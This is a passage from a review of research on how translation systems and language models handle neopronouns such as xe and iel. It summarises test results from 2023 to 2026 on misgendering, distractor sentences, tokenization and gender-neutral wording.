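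### Three recommendations, and who gets to choose

Lauscher and colleagues draw three recommendations from the test and the survey:

1. Developers should treat pronouns as an open word class when they build and test translation systems, and add a wider range of pronouns to their data sets.
2. Where possible, systems should let users decide how to treat pronouns.
3. Where users can't decide, systems should avoid likely misgendering, for example by choosing a translation that does not mention gender.

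The second recommendation applies the 2022 paper's requirement D5 to translation. The recommendation depends on the user knowing which pronouns the person in the text uses. Someone translating an email about a close friend probably knows, but someone reading a foreign news article may not.

Hovy presented a version of this proposal to a wider public in Bocconi University's *How to Make Language Technologies More Inclusive*. He suggests that a translation system could highlight places where pronouns "do not fit its training and experience" and ask readers to choose. He also mentions leaving such pronouns untranslated, though he admits this sounds extreme.

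A highlight would be useful even to a reader who can't answer the question, because it would show that the translation is uncertain at that point. It would also have flagged the Eir-Ring, even if the system couldn't identify *eir* as a pronoun, as long as it could detect that the word was unfamiliar. It would help less with *hen* if a system translates it as *he* with high confidence. A long text full of highlights would soon become tiresome unless the system reused each answer.

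Similar software already exists. Michal Měchura describes Fairslator, a plug-in that asks the user to resolve ambiguities in a text and rewrites the translation to match, in the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)*. It works from English into German, French, Czech and Irish, but Měchura calls the current version only a proof of concept. He says Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple have all introduced features that rewrite translations for a different gender or level of formality. These features are a step towards the second recommendation, but a choice between fixed genders does not meet D5 unless users can also enter their own pronouns.

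### Translation into a neopronoun since 2023

Later research has mostly moved away from English neopronouns. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), for example, tests only *he* and *she*, and acknowledges that this leaves out singular *they* and neopronouns. The later test most similar to the 2023 one uses *they* in the source text and checks for a neopronoun in the translation.

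In *FairTranslate*, Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) asked four openly available language models to translate sentences about people's jobs from English into French. In 806 of the sentences, the correct French used inclusive forms. These included the neopronoun *iel*, which combines *il* ("he") and *elle* ("she"), and nouns such as *diététicien.ne* ("dietitian"), which contain both a masculine and a feminine ending. When simply asked to translate, the models produced such forms in 0 to 5 of the 806 sentences. The largest model achieved the best result, 86, after the researchers told it to avoid gender bias and gave it examples of inclusive French.

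The test was harsher than it looks. The researchers designed 310 of the 806 English sentences to contain no clue to the person's gender, so a masculine or feminine translation was also valid. The instructions with examples also said to use inclusive forms "only if explicitly requested", which may have discouraged the models from using them. But even if all 86 of the best model's successes came from the other 496 sentences, its success rate on those sentences would be only 17%.

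A closer look at 246 sentences containing *they* showed that the problem began with how the English was interpreted. Gemma 2, the smallest model, mostly translated *they* as a plural, usually *ils*, and still did so nearly half the time with extra instructions. Teaching a model the word *iel* would not be enough if it interprets *they* as plural. All four models are now old, so these results are a poor guide to what the best current ones can do.

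### Gender-neutral wording is a different task

Most other recent studies concern wording that avoids gender, such as "people in retirement" in place of a masculine word for pensioners. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), which Lauscher co-wrote, distinguishes this from neopronouns and other new forms, which make non-binary people more visible. A system that is excellent at neutral wording could still translate *xe* badly.

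Savoldi and colleagues tested five open models on translation from English into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek, using sentences from the European Parliament. Each model had to label a sentence as gendered or neutral, then translate it accordingly. The labels were mostly right, but models often labelled a sentence neutral and then used gendered words. Larger models and more detailed instructions helped. Those instructions ruled out newly coined forms, so the scores don't measure how the models handle neopronouns.

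In *Glitter* (2025), Pranav, Hackenbuchner, Lauscher and colleagues included a commercial system, Tower Vesuvius, in their tests. It translated four-sentence English passages containing plural nouns such as *deputies* into German. When the passage gave no clue to gender, the system used a masculine form 84% of the time. When the passage made clear that the people were women, the system used a feminine form only 52% of the time.

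When the researchers asked three other models for gender-fair language, two overcorrected, using it in 75% to 92% of their translations even though many passages were specifically about women or men. Pranav and colleagues point out that this can also do harm, for instance when a translation refers to a group of transgender women with a form that covers all genders. The third recommendation therefore needs a limit. Neutral wording is a good default when a person's gender is unknown or the target language has no word for it, but not when the original text states that someone is a woman.

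Two studies suggest that newer kinds of system do better. *Lost in translation?* (Link, 2025) compared the three services from the 2023 test with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini on translating gender-fair German into English and Italian. The chatbots were significantly more accurate, but they still struggled to include non-binary people, even when prompted to.

Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Gender*, compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on Italian administrative and legal sentences. Some of these named both genders, as in *il lavoratore o la lavoratrice*, "the male worker or the female worker". When asked for a German translation that included everyone, the standard model used non-binary wording for 44.3% of these double forms, and the model that reasons before answering did so for 67.1%. The reasoning model was no better at keeping the same approach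 throughout a sentence.

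## Have newer language models learned to use neopronouns?

In 2023, language models mostly failed to keep using *xe* in English after a text had stated that it was someone's pronoun. This is much easier than translating *xe* into a language with no equivalent, which is hard for anyone. By mid-2025, the best models almost always used *xe* correctly, at least when they only had to fill a gap in a short text about one person. Results are worse on more open-ended tasks and on texts about several people, though many of these results come from older models.

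### The 2023 baseline

Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023), in *MISGENDERED*, wrote ten short templates for each of the five grammatical forms. Each item first declares a person's pronouns. After the declaration that Aamari uses *xe*, one item continues:

> Aamari was very stoic. ___ rarely showed any emotion.

The right answer is *Xe*, but GPT-J, one of the larger models in the test, chose *He*.

The models did not write their answers freely. The researchers filled each gap with the matching form from 11 pronoun sets, eight of them neopronouns, and took the version that a model found most probable as its answer. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. These were the averages for 19 models, all small by today's standards:

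| Pronoun | Correct |
|---|---|
| *he* and *she* | 75.9% |
| *they* | 34.2% |
| *thon* | 18.1% |
| *xe* | 14.1% |
| *ze* | 9.5% |
| *vi* | 1.0% |
| all eight neopronouns | 7.7% |

The conference abstract by Hossain and colleagues gives 31.0% for *they* and 7.6% for neopronouns, probably because it leaves out one model, LLaMA-7B.

Names strongly influenced the models' pronoun choices, even though every item stated the person's pronouns. When the declared pronoun was *he*, the models chose it 92.1% of the time for people with typical men's names, but 34.7% of the time for people with typical women's names. D1, the 2022 requirement not to assume anyone's pronouns, is meant to prevent this kind of error.

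Worked examples in the prompt helped. LLaMA-7B's score on neopronouns rose from 16.5% to 64.7% with 20 examples, while GPT-J's peaked at 45.4% with six and then fell. So even these models could pick up some of the pattern from the prompt, without further training.

### How rare words end up in pieces

Part of the explanation is that the models had seen very few neopronouns. In C4, a huge collection of web text used for training, Hossain and colleagues counted about 220 times as many documents containing forms of *he* as forms of *xe*. Documents that seemed to contain neopronouns often didn't, since some of the hits for *co*, for instance, were the abbreviation for Colorado.

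A word's rarity also affects how a language model processes it. Language models process text as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. Many developers build this vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words such as *her* become single tokens, while rare words stay split into several. *Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) studied models that split *faer* into *fa* and *er*, and *xirself* into *x*, *ir* and *self*. Gendered pronouns averaged 1.20 tokens each and neopronouns 1.87.

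The pieces also occur in many unrelated words, so what a model has learned about *er* combines all those uses and gives little sign that *faer* is a pronoun. Ovalle and colleagues tested whether models knew how a pronoun fits into a sentence by offering them ungrammatical versions with a word such as *the* or *those* before the pronoun. Their largest model handled *xe* more like a noun than a pronoun, preferring an ungrammatical version 92.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% for *he*.

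This is only a correlation between fragmentation and bad grammar, but they also ran an experiment that changed the tokens. They gave a very small model extra training on Wikipedia biographies, after replacing 10% of the gendered pronouns with forms of *xe*. In some versions they also added each form to the vocabulary as a single token.

| Version of the model | Chose the declared *xe* | Preferred an ungrammatical sentence |
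|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.7% | 85.0% |
| Extra training, ordinary tokens | 14.5% | 89.5% |
| Extra training, single tokens | 37.8% | 27.0% |
| Single tokens, training only the layer that represents tokens | 53.6% | 34.8% |

The second and third versions learned from the same text, so the difference between them is good evidence that fragmentation itself harms performance. But the best result from any version was only 58.4%. Single tokens also don't help meet D3, the requirement to accept newly coined pronouns.

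Fragmentation does not seem to be an insurmountable obstacle either. Ovalle and colleagues name GPT-4 and Claude 3 among the models that use byte-pair encoding, and later models from the same two companies do very well on neopronouns. Their experiments help explain why small models failed, but provide little evidence about the best current systems.

### Near-perfect scores in 2025

For *Do They Understand Them?*, researchers ran an updated version of the test, MISGENDERED+, on five newer models in July 2025. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the same eight neopronoun sets, with and without worked examples in the prompt:

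| Model | *he*, no examples | *they*, no examples | Neopronouns, no examples | Neopronouns, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 98.2% | 95.3–98.9% | 93.9–99.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 99.1% | 92.9–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 94.2% | 64.9–85.4% | 89.2–97.9% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 64.4% | 49.1–73.5% | 48.2–88.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 24.0% | 1.2–70.0% | 72.6–97.3% |

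The improvement since 2023 is far too large for small differences between the tests to explain. For GPT-4o and Claude, the gap between neopronouns and *he* had disappeared, and Claude did better on *xe* than on *he*.

Without examples, DeepSeek got *he* right only 21% of the time, immediately after reading that the person uses *he*. A capable model that scores this low has probably misunderstood the task or answered in the wrong format. Its score for *he* rose to 77.9% with examples, which fits this explanation. Its low scores without examples are therefore poor evidence about neopronouns.

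Qwen-Turbo's accuracy depended on the pronoun's grammatical form. Averaged over all the pronouns, it was right 91.2% of the time for the subject form but only 34.2% of the time for the independent possessive, as in "the photo is xyrs".

In the standard item, the declaration lists all five forms, so the model only has to pick the one that fits. This is easier than knowing a neopronoun in advance, but realistic for a chatbot that has asked its users for their pronouns, as the 2022 paper recommended. The test does not measure whether the chatbot would still use the right form fifty messages later.

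It also leaves out nounself, emojiself, numberself and nameself pronouns, which Hossain and colleagues had excluded from the original because they were rare. High scores on eight traditional neopronouns suggest that a model could copy a newer set too, but ambiguous ones such as *star* may be harder. Because the original items have been public since 2023, later models may have been trained on some of them, which would inflate their scores.

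### Inferring gender from a pronoun

In the second task of MISGENDERED+, the model reads a sentence and chooses whether the person is most likely male, female or non-binary. One item introduces Alex, who "was very emotional", and then refers to Alex as *xe*. The answer key lists Alex as non-binary. GPT-4o's answers matched the key 99.2% of the time on average across the groups of names and pronouns, and Claude's matched it 91.4% of the time.

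A high score here is hard to count as a success. The task rewards systems for assuming someone's identity, which breaks D1. The answer key is also more definite than the pronouns justify, because a person who uses *xe* may be a man or a woman, as Hossain and colleagues point out in their paper, and the task has no option for "impossible to tell".

For people with the pronoun *he*, Claude chose "male" 98.5% of the time when they had a man's name, but only 41.7% of the time when they had a woman's name. If it chose "female" in the other cases, the name overrode the pronoun. If it chose "non-binary", that was still an assumption, but a less obvious mistake.

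### Adding a second person

Most real texts mention more than one person. In 2024, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, introduced a test for this situation, with Lauscher as one of the researchers. They use the term pronoun fidelity for a model's ability to go on using the pronoun that a text has already given for a person. Their data set, RUFF, works in three steps:

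1. An introduction gives someone a pronoun. For example, an accountant has eaten a big meal, so *her* stomach is full.
2. Up to five "distractor" sentences describe someone else with a different pronoun, such as a taxpayer who needs coffee because *their* day started early.
3. The last sentence returns to the accountant and leaves a gap before "charges for preparing tax returns". The answer is *her*.

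Two people, tested on 600 items each, got 99.8% right. Many of the models also did well without distractors, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was right 96% of the time for *xe*. (Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts in training.) But a single distractor sentence lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With five distractors, the largest Llama 2 model was right 37% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four pronouns.

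The most common mistake was to repeat the other person's pronoun. This suggests that some of the models' success without distractors came from copying the most recent pronoun rather than keeping track of who used which. BERT-style models, which read the text on both sides of a gap, resisted distraction much better than models that predict each word from the words before it, as most chatbots do.

Gautam and colleagues tested models from 2023 and earlier, so the 34-point drop is not a reliable estimate for current chatbots. It does show that a model can score high on texts about one person and still have a serious weakness.

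### The same test in German

*GRUFF*, which Lauscher also co-wrote, is a German version from 2026. German gives a model more clues to the right pronoun, because the article and noun usually show gender too. *Die Tierärztin* is a female vet, so *sie* ("she") follows. *GRUFF* also includes gender-neutral forms such as *dier Tierarzt\*in*, paired with the neopronouns *xier* and *en*.

When the text had not yet given a pronoun, the seven open models almost always chose *er* ("he") or *sie* correctly from the noun, but almost never a neopronoun, even after a gender-neutral noun. Once the text had given the pronoun, average accuracy across items with zero to five distractors was:

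| Pronoun | Correct |
|---|---|
| *er* | 66.5% |
| *sie* | 63.2% |
| *xier* | 66.7% |
| *en* | 23.5% |

The differences between *er*, *sie* and *xier* were not statistically significant, though the scores for *xier* varied much more. The result for *en* was about what guessing among four options would give. As in the Dutch co-reference experiment, success with one neopronoun did not guarantee success with another.

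The averages are low partly because distractors caused large drops in German too, despite the extra clues from articles and nouns. The researchers didn't test chat or reasoning models, and they had each model rank four ready-made sentences rather than write its own. The results therefore don't show how a current chatbot would treat someone who uses *xier*.

### Does training in reasoning help?

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, seem suited to keeping track of who uses which pronoun. In *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, Gautam (2026) compared six open models with versions given extra training on worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, mostly in mathematics, code and logic.

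Average accuracy on six pronoun tests rose by 31% in relative terms, so a score of 40% would rise to about 52%. Some of the reasoning was sensible. Given a sentence about lending money to Elijah, whose pronouns are ae/aer/aer, one model wrote that it was not very familiar with these pronouns, compared them with *him* and *them*, and correctly chose *aer*. A person might work out a new pronoun in a similar way, although the steps a model writes down may not be what produces its answer.

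The average probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning. Five of the six original models had no training in following instructions, so the extra training also taught them to answer the question properly. The sixth, Llama-70B, already had that training, and it got worse on both pronoun fidelity tests that involve only one person. When a test included a second person, the improved models did only slightly better than chance. They are much smaller than today's leading reasoning models, so the experiment is weak evidence about those models either way.

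### Filling a gap is not the same as writing

Most of these tests measure which pronoun a model ranks highest or puts in a gap, while users mostly see text that a model has written freely. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, converted three existing tests to run each one both ways on six open models. The two methods gave different verdicts on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of those with *xe*. For the items from Hossain and colleagues, the two sets of results were almost uncorrelated.

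Some of this disagreement comes from a crude automatic check, which looks only at the first pronoun the model writes, even if it refers to someone else. The researchers therefore read 2,400 of the texts themselves. They found behaviour that a gap-filling test can't detect:

- Models often avoided pronouns by repeating the name or job title. Llama-70B did this particularly often for people who use *xe*, while using other pronouns correctly.
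- Some models added gendered words, such as stating that Elizabeth "is a girl" after reading that Elizabeth's pronouns are he/him/his.
- Some spread a pronoun to other people, so that a programmer who uses *xe* had a boss who also used *xe*.

Repeating a person's name instead of using a pronoun does not misgender them, and many people in the 2022 translation survey liked solutions that avoid gender. But a system that writes *she* for some people and never writes *xe* for people who use it has not really learned to use *xe*. Models used the right pronoun more often when the prompt included a sentence that used it correctly, so a system could do better by adding such a sentence.

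*ProText* tests writing more realistically, but only with established pronouns. In April 2025, it had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts, once in a journalistic style and once as humour. When the original used *he* or *she*, the models misgendered the main person less than 5% of the time. When it used *they* or no pronoun, they often introduced *he* or *she*, usually in line with stereotypes. In a message that called a Mrs. Thompson *they*, GPT-4o changed the pronoun to *she* in its own prose but left *they* in a quotation. Gemini changed a Mr. Jackson, whom the text called *they*, to "the Jacksons".

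GPT-4o scored 98.2% on *they* in MISGENDERED+ only a few months later. The most likely reason for the contrast is that MISGENDERED+ states the person's pronouns and then asks for one, whereas a rewriting task requires the model to keep track of the pronoun while changing the style. Summarising poses a similar risk, but the researchers did not test it. Eight frequent users of neopronouns read the texts at the researchers' request and confirmed that simply replacing *they* with a neopronoun would work, so the test should be easy to extend.

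*GRUFF*, Gautam and *ProText* all date from 2026, but none tested a model released that year. The newest models with neopronoun scores in this group of studies are from July 2025. Newer systems may well be better at rewriting and at keeping two people distinct, but the high scores for filling gaps are not enough to show that they are.
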